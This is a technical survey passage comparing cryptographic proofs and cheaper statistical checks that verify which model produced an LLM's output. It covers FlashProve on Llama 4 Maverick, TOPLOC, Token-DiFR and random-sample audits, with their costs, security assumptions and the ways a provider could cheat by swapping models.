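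### The results side by side

The table gives one result for each system with published timings, along with zkLLM and DeepProve from earlier sections. The next section covers FlashProve, which was used on a much larger model.

| System | Model (active weights) | Hardware | Tokens covered | Proving time | Proof size | Verification time | Whole model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2 (124 million) | 16-core CPU | 32 | 21.8 s | 101 KB | 0.35 s | Blocks only, no choice of token |
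| zkPyTorch | Llama 3 (8 billion) | One CPU thread | – | 150 s per token | – | – | Presented as complete |
| ZKTorch | Llama 2 (7 billion) | 64 CPU threads, 4 TB of memory | 1 | 44 minutes | 22.85 MB | 100 s | Yes, one forward pass |
| ZK-DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 (37 billion) | Desktop computer | 24 | 57 hours for one matrix product | 32–36 KB | 0.32 s | No, separate components |
| NanoZK | Test block of width 128 (about 0.2 million) | One CPU | – | 94.2 s | 5.7 KB | 1.75 s for attention | No, one small block |
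| Attestable | Gemma 4 (31 billion) | One H100 GPU | 16,000 | About 5 minutes | 4.35–7.92 MiB | 0.16–0.65 s | Presented as complete |
| zkLLM | Llama 2 (13 billion) | One A100 GPU | 2,048 | 13 minutes | 188 kB | 3.95 s | Presented as complete, no choice of token |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 (124 million) | 24-core CPU | 512 | 7.6 minutes | 10.7 MiB | 1.3 s | Yes, with greedy decoding |

### Why the rows don't form a ranking

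How researchers count tokens can affect a comparison more than the quality of the prover does. DeepProve's documentation puts zkGPT at about 20 seconds per token, which is close to the time for an entire zkGPT pass. That pass covers 32 positions, so zkGPT takes 0.68 seconds per position. DeepProve takes 0.34 seconds per position at the rate in its paper, so it is about twice as fast by this count. Gailly and colleagues report that DeepProve has an advantage of 20 to 60 times over earlier work. Counting per new token is defensible, because zkGPT as published can't prove a finished reply, so each pass yields at most one new token. But most of DeepProve's advantage then comes from covering the whole text at once.

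Figures for a single system can vary widely. For ZKML on GPT-2, Qu and colleagues measured 4,026 seconds, while *ZKTorch* gives 3,601 seconds in one comparison and 159 seconds per token in another. The longer times presumably cover many tokens.

Proving speeds for different models and texts can be compared by multiplying the active weights by the number of tokens and dividing by the proving time. This gives about 2.6 million weight uses per second for ZKTorch, 33 billion for zkLLM and 1.6 trillion for Attestable. The measure favours long texts, because the tokens in a proof can share much of the work on the weights, and ZKTorch's test had only one token. zkPyTorch reaches 53 million on one thread, 20 times ZKTorch's rate on 64 threads. A long text could explain part of that difference, but we can't tell how much without knowing the length.

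Adjusting for hardware is also difficult. Qu and colleagues ran zkLLM on GPT-2 with an A100 GPU, and it took 15.8 seconds, while zkGPT took 21.8 seconds on a CPU. They argue that zkGPT is still far more efficient, because the A100 can perform 312 trillion operations per second, about 30 times their CPU's 10.2 trillion. But the GPU figure is for special units that multiply 16-bit numbers, and these units are of little use for arithmetic in a 254-bit field. For ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the A100 is rated at 19.5 trillion, only about twice the CPU's figure. zkGPT may still be more efficient, but by much less than a factor of 30.

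Some comparisons match part of a model against a whole one. NanoZK lists 6.9 KB and 68 seconds beside zkGPT's 101 KB and 21.8 seconds, but the NanoZK figures are for only one of twelve blocks. Wang says a test on the same hardware was impossible because zkGPT and zkLLM had no public code, but Qu and colleagues link to zkGPT's code, and Anchuri and colleagues ran zkLLM's for the test described earlier.

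The reported times also differ in whether they include work that the provider does only once. zkGPT's 21.8 seconds exclude the commitment to the weights. For zkLLM on Llama 2 13B, this commitment takes 986 seconds, longer than the proof. NanoZK's feed-forward part takes 6.3 seconds to prove, or 43 seconds with the setup, which a provider can reuse for any request of the same shape. An evaluator who needs a single proof of a new model has to wait for the one-off work as well as the proof.

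The systems also rely on different security assumptions. ZKTorch's commitments use public parameters derived from a secret number, and anyone who knew that number could forge proofs. To prevent this, a group of people generates the parameters jointly, and the number stays secret as long as at least one of them is honest. zkGPT, NanoZK and ZK-DeepSeek don't need this setup. But all four systems assume that discrete logarithms on elliptic curves are hard to compute, and a large quantum computer could compute them. Proofs that rely only on hash functions have no known weakness of this kind.

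The systems also differ in how secure they are. zkGPT's elliptic curve provides about 100 bits of security, which means the best known attack takes roughly 2¹⁰⁰ steps. Wang's analysis of NanoZK assumes 128 bits, or about 268 million times as many steps. Attestable claims 100 bits and resistance to quantum computers, but outsiders can't check either claim until the company publishes its proof system.

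## How did a proof reach a 400-billion-parameter model, and what does it leave out?

Among the systems in the table above with a proof presented as complete, Attestable's covers the largest model, at 31 billion weights. FlashProve covers Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion, and its prover needs only one GPU. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built it with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, which develops proof systems for blockchains. They released it in November 2026 as a research prototype. Razzaq attributes its speed to three decisions: the prover's work grows with the number of active weights instead of the total, the weights stream in from the host machine's memory, and the prover handles many requests together after the replies are complete.

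### The commitment and its expiry

The researchers started from a public 4-bit version of Maverick and converted it to integers. The converted weights take up about 232 GB, or 4.6 bits each. The 39-minute commitment step encodes them and produces fairly small files. *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026), a summary of the technical report for the Chinese technology site Zhidx, gives 2.15 GB for the provider to keep and 6.24 MB for each customer to download once. Pogorelec puts the download at 6.5 MB, which is the same amount if 孙 counts a megabyte as 1,048,576 bytes. The provider's 2.15 GB is less than 1% of the size of the weights, so it can't hold the whole encoding. The prover presumably recomputes the parts it needs, as *Sable* does.

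The limit of about 16 million requests per commitment most likely comes from zero knowledge. In the earlier example, the weights 3 and 5 are encoded as values of the polynomial 3 + 5t. Each proof has to reveal a few encoded values, and any two are enough to work out both weights. The provider can hide the weights by adding a secret random term, which makes the polynomial 3 + 5t + rt². A single value (at any t except 0) then reveals nothing, but anyone with two values can eliminate r and learn something about the weights. A provider that expects to reveal more values has to add more random terms at the start, and it needs a new commitment when those terms run out. Song calls this problem "wear-out" and designed *FlashProve-Next* to avoid it.

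At 110 tokens per second, a single GPU would take nearly five years to use up a commitment, while a provider with 1,000 GPUs making proofs would take about 41 hours.

### From a record of the computation to a proof

The provider sends the reply first. Separate hardware later reruns the computation from a full record of the exchange and logs each step, including the matrix products, the roundings and the functions between them.

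FlashProve turns this record into a proof by starting from an interactive oracle proof, in which the prover writes very long messages and the verifier reads only a few randomly chosen positions. These messages are too long to send to a customer, so the prover commits to each one with a hash tree, picks the positions by the Fiat–Shamir method and reveals only the values there, with the hashes that link them to the top of the tree. In a tree over 16.8 million values, each revealed value needs 24 hashes, or 768 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. Thousands of these sets of hashes add up to megabytes, which helps explain why a FlashProve proof takes 18.78 MB while zkGPT's elliptic-curve proof takes 101 KB.

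In return, the proof avoids elliptic curves' weakness to quantum computers. Razzaq notes that Starknet, a network that proves batches of blockchain transactions, uses proofs from the same family. FlashProve targets 128-bit security.

The proof hides the weights, the intermediate values and the choice of experts, but not the architecture. Revealing the architecture doesn't matter for Maverick, which Meta has published. But the developer of a secret model would have to reveal the number and width of its layers, which Song treats as trade secrets that a proof should protect.

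### Proving that the right expert ran

Each mixture-of-experts layer in Maverick has 128 routed experts and one shared expert. Every token goes through the shared expert and the routed expert with the highest router score. FlashProve records only the experts that ran, so it skips the arithmetic of the other 127.

Without a check on the router, this shortcut would let a provider cheat by keeping just one routed expert in each layer and sending every token to it. The model would shrink from 400 billion weights to about 17 billion and fit on a single GPU at 8 bits per weight. Each token would take as many multiplications as before, all using committed weights, but the replies would come from a much worse model.

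FlashProve therefore also proves the choice of expert. If three experts have router scores of 5, 9 and 2, a prover can show that the second has the highest score by proving that 9 − 5 and 9 − 2 are not negative. With 128 experts, this takes 127 comparisons per token, or about 130,000 per layer for a request of 1,024 tokens. The whole forward pass takes about 17 trillion multiplications, so the comparisons are a small part of the work. The scores and the expert's number stay in the witness because a customer who saw which experts ran could learn something about the weights.

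A request of 1,024 tokens averages eight tokens per routed expert, so it probably still reaches most of the experts. The prover saves the arithmetic for experts that a given token doesn't use, but nearly all the weights still have to pass through the GPU.

### Streaming and batching

Streaming the weights from the host machine's memory takes little time. A single pass through 232 GB would take about 4.6 seconds over a connection that carries 50 GB per second, or 0.2 seconds per request if the prover loads each segment once for a batch of 24 requests.

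孙 reports that batching also lets the GPU run some of the proving steps for different requests at the same time, and that all requests in a batch use the same data for checking the weight commitment. A batch of 24 requests takes 223 seconds, compared with 23 minutes for the same requests one after another. Each customer still gets a separate proof.

### Which tokens a proof checks

In the main test, each proof covers a window of 1,024 tokens but checks only one output token, the one directly after the prompt. The paper *Maverick* (2026), which shares its name with Meta's model and covers a different way of checking inference, therefore describes FlashProve's single-request result as 58.8 seconds to prove one next token. A batch of 24 proofs checks 24 tokens in 223 seconds, or about one every nine seconds. The headline rate of 110 tokens per second counts every token the prover processes,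 and nearly all of the tokens in this test belong to the prompt.

The researchers also tried checking every token of a reply, and the proving time didn't change measurably, as expected from a single pass over the finished text. Counting only the reply tokens, the rate in this test was about 39.1 per second, or 36% of the headline rate, so the replies seem to have filled about 360 of the 1,024 positions.

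A customer who wants to know where a whole reply came from needs the every-token setting, even though its test is looser than greedy choice. With the default setting, a 360-token reply would need 360 proofs, which would use about 56 minutes of GPU time and take up 6.8 GB.

### Comparison with VerInf

VerInf, an open-source prover, produced a proof for Maverick before FlashProve did, but took much longer, according to the published results that 孙 cites.

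| | VerInf | FlashProve, one request |
|---|---|---|
| Prover's hardware | One DGX Spark | One H100 GPU and 24 CPU cores |
| Tokens processed | 1,000 | 1,024 |
| Proving time | 14.3 hours | 58 seconds |
| Proof size | 93.6 GB | 18.78 MB |
| Verification time | 17.7 hours on 20 CPU cores | 17 seconds on 24 CPU threads |

FlashProve is nearly 900 times faster by these figures, but the machines are very different. The DGX Spark is Nvidia's desktop computer for AI work. Its 128 GB of memory can't hold Maverick's weights even at 4 bits each, and an H100 reads its memory about twelve times as fast. If memory speed were the bottleneck, the hardware would account for a factor of twelve and the prover's design for the remaining factor of about 75. The real split could be quite different, since VerInf may have spent much of its time loading weights from a disk. The tasks also differ, because VerInf's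 proof covers the forward pass over 1,000 tokens, while FlashProve's also covers the choice of the next token.

Proof size is the fairest comparison because it doesn't depend on the prover's hardware, and FlashProve's proof is about 5,000 times smaller than VerInf's. VerInf's proof is 40% of the size of FlashProve's copy of the weights, and checking it takes longer than making it. Few customers could use a proof that large and slow to check, no matter how fast the provider's machines were.

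### What the overhead of 72 to 94 measures

The researchers compared the GPU time for proving a batch with the GPU time that the serving program vLLM used for prefill on the same requests. vLLM ran an 8-bit floating-point version of Maverick on eight H100s, and the comparison counts the time of all eight. A ratio of 72 implies that prefill for 24 requests took about 3.1 GPU-seconds, compared with 223 for the proofs. Because the eight GPUs work in parallel, prefill took about 0.4 seconds of elapsed time, and proving took nearly 600 times as long.

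At the heaviest load tested, the ratio is 94, so a provider would need another 94 GPUs to prove everything one GPU reads. This is a serious obstacle to the regulatory use Anthropic has in mind, in which a company would prove that its chips had been running a model rather than training a new one.

As with *Sable*, the ratio of proving time to serving time would be lower for replies that the server generated one token at a time. If decoding a token took ten times as much GPU time as prefilling one, a window with 660 prompt tokens and 364 reply tokens would take about 0.54 GPU-seconds to serve and 9.3 to prove, a ratio of 17.

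Other changes would raise the ratio. If the provider doubled its prefill speed with newer GPUs and kept the prover on an H100, the ratio would rise to between 144 and 188. Moving the prover to the new GPUs would help less than expected, because much of the progress in recent GPUs is in low-precision multiplication. Prefix caching could raise the ratio even more. Many requests to a service begin with the same instructions, and the server can process these once and reuse the result. If 900 of the 1,024 tokens were cached, the server would process only 124, and a proof that still covered the full window would take about 600 times as much GPU time as the server did.

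Song, who gives the range as 71 to 93, objects that the provider takes on this overhead to prove something about the wrong model, an integer stand-in for the floating-point one that customers use. The ratio also mixes the two versions of Maverick, since the proving time is for the integer model and the prefill time is for the floating-point one. If the provider served the integer model instead, the proving time should be compared with an integer server's prefill time. *Sable*'s server takes about 2.8 times as long as a standard one to read a prompt. With the same slowdown, FlashProve's overhead would fall from 72 to about 26, although the provider would spend more on serving and no less on proofs.

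In *Maverick*, the server does no work beyond normal inference, because the customer's own machine checks the results while the text is being generated. The customer has to do much more and take part in every request, whereas anyone can check a FlashProve proof later without a GPU. 孙 reports that some users of the social network X asked who would pay for such proofs.

### A million tokens

A million tokens fill 977 windows of 1,024 tokens. The first column below includes all the tokens in each window. The second includes only reply tokens, about 364 per window, and its figures depend on the assumption that checking every token leaves the proof size and verification time unchanged.

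| | One million tokens in total | One million reply tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs to make and check | 977 | About 2,750 |
| GPU time in batches of 24 | 2.5 hours | 7.1 hours |
| Size of all the proofs | 18.3 GB | 52 GB |
| Verification on one CPU thread | 5.7 hours | 16 hours |

GPU rental is not the main difficulty at this scale. Solberg's cost estimate for *Sable* implies a price of about $2.50 per GPU-hour. At that price, proving would cost about $6 per million total tokens and about $18 per million reply tokens, excluding any extra charge for 290 GB of host memory. A provider that proved each request as it came in would need 15.7 GPU-hours, or about $39, for the first column.

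The burden on the customer is harder to dismiss. A window of 1,024 tokens holds about 4 KB of text, so the proof is several thousand times larger than the exchange it covers. Verifying a proof takes 21 seconds on one processor thread and 17 on 24, so a customer with many proofs would finish sooner by giving each its own thread. If the threads didn't slow each other down, 24 of them could check all 977 proofs in about 14 minutes, compared with 4.6 hours if all 24 worked on one proof at a time.

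### The limits in a practical case

Anthropic suggests that before releasing code, a company could use such a proof to show that a particular model had spent at least a million tokens examining a patch without finding a vulnerability. 孙 calls this a proof of not having obtained a given result. FlashProve's current limits would make such a proof much less informative than it sounds.

The patch, the instructions and the reply would have to fit into 1,024 tokens, or about 770 words, while Maverick accepts up to a million tokens. The company would have to cut a larger patch into pieces, and the model could never compare code in one piece with code in another. It could follow up on an earlier idea only if the company copied that idea into the next prompt. A million reply tokens would come from about 2,750 short, separate reviews of the code rather than one long investigation.

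With greedy choice, asking the same question twice gives the same reply, so the company would have to write thousands of different prompts, and it could make them unhelpful. It could also leave out any attempt in which the model did find a vulnerability, since a proof covers only the exchanges the provider chooses to prove. An outside auditor could prevent some of this by choosing the prompts and demanding a proof for each one.

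The proof shows that an integer version of the model, built from 4-bit weights, examined the code. This version sometimes ranks a different token first than the version customers use, and it may be worse at finding vulnerabilities.

A release can wait a few minutes for a proof, so the delay hardly matters here. It is a serious problem when the purpose is to detect an attacker who has broken into the server, because the attacker can smuggle secrets out in replies before the proof is finished.

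### Formal verification

A small mistake in a proof system's design or code can let a forged proof through. The researchers therefore used Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer checks line by line. They proved that the FlashProve protocol has soundness, zero knowledge, and completeness, which means that the verifier accepts honest proofs.

They also wrote a verifier in Lean and proved that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. It is slow, so customers would normally use a second verifier, written in C++. The two agreed on every test proof. That is good evidence that the C++ verifier is correct, but it is weaker than a theorem, because a forger would look for malformed proofs that nobody had thought to test. A cautious customer could run an important proof through both verifiers.

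The Lean proofs also don't settle whether the theorem describes the right thing. According to Pogorelec, FlashProve has three versions (the paper, the protocol as written in Lean and the running code), and the researchers don't promise that they match. Someone has to compare the Lean statements with the paper, and the release includes an interactive tool to help with this. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) make the same point about formal verification in general: a checked proof verifies only its own model and specification. They work at Runtime Verification, which sells this kind of analysis. They argue that as AI makes proofs easier to write, choosing what to prove becomes the difficult part.

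A poor choice of theorem could be hard to spot. If the Lean theorem left out the link to the commitment, Lean would still accept a correct proof of it, but a provider could satisfy it with any model. Proof assistants also can't remove some assumptions. Security proofs for hash-based systems usually treat the hash function as perfectly random, which nobody can prove about a real one.

None of the prover has been formally verified. This is less of a problem for customers, because a faulty prover can't make a sound verifier accept a false statement. At worst, an honest provider's proofs fail. The risk is greater for the provider, because zero knowledge depends on the prover's secret random numbers. Suppose a bug made the prover hide the weights 3 and 5 by adding the same random number, 6, to both. Modulo 7 this gives 2 and 4, which reveals that the second weight is 2 larger than the first. The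 verifier would still accept the proof, and the provider might not notice the leak until it had released many proofs. A company with secret weights would therefore want an independent audit of the prover before releasing any.

Song's *FlashProve-Next* also comes with Lean proofs, with 696 definitions and theorems in 28 modules, that cover soundness and several parts of the protocol. However, Song lists part of the argument for zero knowledge as still open for its newest and fastest prover. FlashProve's Lean proofs do include zero knowledge for the protocol, so an auditor's remaining task is to check that the prover follows the protocol.

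## When is a cheaper check enough?

A provider can avoid most of the computation that full proofs require if the checker accepts a weaker guarantee. The checker can give up certainty about each reply, the provider can let the checker see the weights, or both can rely on something besides cryptography, such as servers that don't collude. *Sable* lets the checker see the weights, which is why Solberg presents it as a tool for auditors of openly published models.

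Which of these is acceptable depends mostly on what kind of cheating the checker expects. A provider that swaps models to save money has to do it often, so a checker gets many chances to notice. This kind of cheating may be common. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study in which 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models gave outputs that didn't fit the published weights. Someone who wants to alter one particular reply has to cheat only once, and most checks that use little compute would probably miss it.

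### Fingerprints of internal values

If the weights are public, a checker can rerun the model and compare its internal values with the provider's. The two won't match exactly because of rounding differences, and the provider would have to store a lot of data. For Llama-3.1-8B, the last layer's values take up 262 KB per 32 tokens. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) reduces this to 258 bytes by keeping only the 128 largest values. Rounding affects the largest values least, because the worst errors arise when two nearly equal numbers cancel and leave a small remainder.

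The provider sends the coefficients of a polynomial that passes through these values, modulo a number that keeps their positions distinct, but doesn't send the positions themselves. Suppose the two largest values are a 5 at position 3 and a 4 at position 10. Modulo 11, the line 7 + 3x passes through both, since it gives 16 (which is 5) at position 3 and 37 (which is 4) at position 10. The checker reruns the model, finds its own largest values and evaluates the line at their positions. If the provider used another model, the checker's largest values might be at positions 6 and 9, where the line gives 3 and 1, which probably won't match the checker's values. In the real system, 128 coefficients of two bytes each and two bytes for the modulus make up the 258 bytes.

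The checker can process the whole reply in one prefill pass. Ong and colleagues write that this is up to 100 times faster than generating the reply, but they take the ratio from other work. Karvonen and colleagues put the usual gain in throughput at three to five times.

In tests with 2,000 prompts and four models, the check accepted every honest reply and rejected every reply from a different model. It also caught hidden instructions, such as one to always praise tacos, and the use of 16-bit arithmetic instead of 32-bit. Honest replies still passed when the provider and checker used different GPUs.

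These are fairly large changes, and a provider may prefer a subtler one to save money, such as switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. In preliminary experiments, Ong and colleagues could tell these apart only by a small margin, and they expect this to work reliably only if the checker uses the same type of hardware and attention software. The guarantee also rests only on experiments. A reply can pass even if 90 of the 128 values have the wrong exponent, but honest runs on different GPUs and attention software had at most 28 wrong, and a provider could try to exploit that gap.

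The fingerprints don't show how the provider chose the tokens, and neither does a proof of the scores alone. A provider can avoid most of the decoding work without detection by writing the reply with a small model and then running the large model once over the finished text.

### Replaying the random choices

Karvonen and colleagues address this problem with Token-DiFR, which checks the tokens themselves. The provider and the checker share the seed for Gumbel-max sampling. The checker runs the model over the finished text, adds the same random noise to the scores, and subtracts the total for the provider's token from the highest total to get a divergence. In the earlier example, the totals were 3.25 for token B and 1.81 for token A, so sending B gives a divergence of 0 and sending A gives 3.25 − 1.81 = 1.44. The checker caps extreme values and averages the results over many tokens.

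Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights, using about a million tokens for each configuration. Over 98% of the tokens from honest runs matched exactly. The check detected a model with 4-bit weights almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting that the cached keys and values were stored in 8 bits took more tokens, typically 1,000 to 5,000, because small changes like this leave more than 95% of the tokens the same.

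Hardware differences make the smallest changes harder to detect. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average couldn't reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 when the honest runs came from a mix of GPU types. With matching hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to distinguish them.

Without the shared seed, a checker can only measure how probable the tokens are on average, and a provider can manipulate that average. When Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a 4-bit model until its average token probability matched the original's, a check based on probabilities did little better than chance, while Token-DiFR still detected the change.

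Token-DiFR needs no extra data from the provider and no changes to vLLM, but the checker must have the weights. It therefore suits developers checking their own servers and customers of open models, but not customers of secret models. Customers who can't set the seed can still test a provider with greedy decoding, which doesn't need one. However, a dishonest provider could use the right model only for greedy requests.

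The result also applies to a batch of text, not to each reply. An average over 5,000 tokens might cover ten replies, and one altered word would hardly change it. A related method, Activation-DiFR, needs much less text. The provider multiplies the model's internal values by a random matrix, which compresses them to a few numbers, and the checker does the same. The method detected 4-bit weights after two tokens and needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC. Like TOPLOC, it doesn't check how the provider chose the tokens, so a cautious checker would use both methods, though both guarantees are empirical.

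### Opening random paths

Anchuri and colleagues designed a check for customers who hold only a commitment to the weights. The provider runs the model and commits to all the intermediate values with a hash tree. The customer then picks an output value at random. The provider reveals that value, the values that fed into it and the weights that connect them, and the customer recomputes the output value. The customer then picks one of the values that fed into it and repeats the check, layer by layer, until the path reaches the prompt.

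Checking a single randomly chosen value would be simpler but less effective. Two models often have similar values in their early layers, so a check there would probably pass even if the output came from the wrong model. A full path always includes the later layers and connects the output to the customer's prompt.

On Llama-2-7B, the provider needed 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the values, compared with 388.3 seconds for a zkLLM proof on the same machine. The path proof is about 3.4 MB and takes 12.44 milliseconds to check. It isn't zero-knowledge, and about half of it is weights. Judging by its size, each proof reveals roughly 800,000 of them, so a customer would need at least 9,000 proofs to collect all seven billion. A provider with secret weights could allow a few such checks but couldn't attach a proof to every reply.

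The guarantee is partly proved. Anchuri and colleagues prove that the check catches a provider that runs a different model and commits to that model's real values, provided the two models' values differ enough and random paths are likely to reveal the difference. When they tested these conditions on the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B, which have similar weights, the values differed measurably on every path tested. They also tried to forge values that would fit the committed weights, and none of about 3.5 million paths came close to passing.

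A provider that runs the right model but tampers with its computation is much harder to catch. Suppose it changes one of the 4,096 values just before the output and computes the token scores correctly from there. A large enough change can make the model choose a different token, but a path reveals the error only if it passes through that value, which one path in 4,096 does. The customer would need to check about 2,800 paths for an even chance of finding the error. Anchuri and colleagues describe full protection against such attacks on language models as an open problem.

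The low odds of catching an error also rule out the Fiat–Shamir method, because the provider could retry in private until it got a path that missed the error. The customer therefore has to send the random choice after receiving the commitment, and can't easily pass the proof on to someone else.

Anchuri and colleagues also describe a method that uses two competing servers, at least one of which must be honest. If the servers disagree, the customer asks both for a value from halfway through the computation. If the values match, the error is in the second half; otherwise, it's in the first. Repeating this narrows a billion steps to one in about 30 rounds, and the customer then checks only that step.

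### Hidden test tokens

A customer could also mix test questions with known answers into a prompt. A provider that can read the prompt could recognise these questions and use the right model only for them. Pal, Zahran and colleagues prevent this by hiding the prompt from the provider (*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, 2026). One way is two-party computation, which splits every number into two random-looking parts and sends each part to a different server. For example, a 5 might be split into a 2 and a 3 when working modulo 7. The servers run the model on their parts without learning the prompt, as long as they don't share those parts with each other.

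The customer inserts three test tokens at random positions and changes the attention settings so that the tokens don't affect the real prompt. A trusted party has already computed the correct scores for many such sets of tokens. The customer compares the returned scores with these to check the model's identity.

The fingerprints can reveal even a single step of further training. Pal and colleagues add up the differences between all the scores. Honest runs differed by at most 10.91 in total, while one step of further training changed the total by at least 471, and 8-bit weights changed it by at least 3,499. Pal and colleagues therefore recommend rejecting any total above a threshold of 15 to 20.

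However, the fingerprint covers only the test tokens. A provider that skips one token of a 128-token prompt has a 98% chance of avoiding all three test tokens, and one that skips about half the tokens passes about 12% of the time. To prevent this, Pal and colleagues add one of 100 noise patterns to the prompt and train a small program to recognise the pattern from the result at each position. A provider that skips a position has to guess the pattern, and succeeds 1% of the time.

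The program is correct about 99% of the time, which isn't enough for long prompts. If its errors were independent, at least one of 128 positions would fail in 72% of honest runs. The customer could tolerate a few failures, but then the provider could skip a few tokens.

On an A100 GPU, the hidden-token method took 22.1 seconds to produce one token with Llama-2-7B, compared with 369.7 seconds for zkLLM. For 100 tokens, it took 2,260 seconds and zkLLM took 35,860, about 16 times as long. But the zkLLM times include a new proof for every token. As shown above, one zkLLM proof can cover 2,048 tokens in 620 seconds on this type of GPU, so a prover that waited for the finished reply and proved it all at once would be faster than the hidden-token method, even for 100 tokens. The hidden-token method makes more sense for customers who want to keep their prompts private anyway.

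It also requires public weights, although the customer needs only the first and last parts of the model. The guarantee depends on the servers not colluding and on measurements of the fingerprints and noise patterns, so it is empirical even where the encryption has a proof.

The main alternative that doesn't rely on mathematics is attestation by secure hardware. A chip runs software in protected memory and signs a statement about what it loaded. This is available now and avoids the computational overhead of proving, but the customer has to trust the chip's maker. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, the vendor's guarantee for the H100 excludes sophisticated physical attacks, and the provider may well have physical access to the chip.

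### Full proofs for a random sample

Papers on cheaper checks sometimes overstate how long a full proof takes. Ong and colleagues estimate that zkLLM would need 23 days to commit to the weights of Llama-2-13B and another 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply, and Karvonen and colleagues repeat the estimate. The estimate multiplies the time for one commitment and the time for one proof by 2,000. But the provider commits to the weights only once, and proving a single pass over a text of that length takes about 13 minutes.

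FlashProve is still too slow to prove every reply, but a provider can make full proofs for a random sample. If it proves 1% of requests, the 72-fold overhead falls to an average of 0.72 times the normal prefill time. For 10,000 requests of 1,024 tokens, the 100 proofs take about 15 minutes on one H100, compared with 26 hours to prove every request. The weights stay secret, and each proof is as sound as before.

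Suppose the provider swaps the model on 10% of the 10,000 requests. Each of the 1,000 swapped replies has a 99% chance of avoiding the audit, so the chance that all of them do is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. The table shows how that chance depends on the number of swapped replies.

| Swapped replies | Chance that none is audited, at 1% | Chance that none is audited, at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% |
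| 10 | 90% | 35% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.003% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | Practically zero |

Auditing 10% of requests would catch much rarer cheating, but proving would then take 7.2 times as long as prefill. A provider could also audit far fewer requests. IMMACULATE, a selective auditing system from Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), aims to detect model swaps, coarser number formats and inflated token counts. It reduced throughput by less than 1% in their tests. If FlashProve's proving time were limited to 1% of total prefill time, a provider could prove one in every 7,200 requests. On average, it could then swap 7,200 replies before an audit caught one, but this audit rate would still expose a large service that cheated routinely.

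Penalties can make a low audit rate more effective. If each swap saves the provider one cent and has a 1% chance of detection, a penalty of more than one dollar per detected swap makes cheating unprofitable on average. This deters a provider that wants to save money, but not an attacker with other motives.

All these calculations assume that the provider commits to its requests and replies before anyone knows which ones the auditor will select. If the provider knew the selection in advance, it could use the right model only for those requests. If it could change its records after the selection, it could replace a bad reply with a good one and prove the good one. The provider could commit by hashing the day's requests, replies and seeds into a tree and publishing the top hash. The auditor would then choose entries using random numbers that the provider couldn't predict. *A system overview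 for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a similar arrangement for data centres, in which devices on the network record the traffic and auditors check a random sample of the committed records.

The provider could still leave bad replies out of the tree, so customers need a way to check that the tree includes their replies. A missing proof has to count as a failed audit, or the provider could refuse to prove the swapped replies. The provider also has to serve the same integer model it proves, or some honest replies would fail the audit.

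Random audits don't help much when one bad reply can do the damage. If an attacker changes a single reply to make an AI agent send a payment, a 1% audit misses it 99% of the time. To catch it 99% of the time, the provider would have to prove 99% of its replies, which saves almost no work compared with proving them all. The operator would instead have to require a proof before the payment, as described for agents above.
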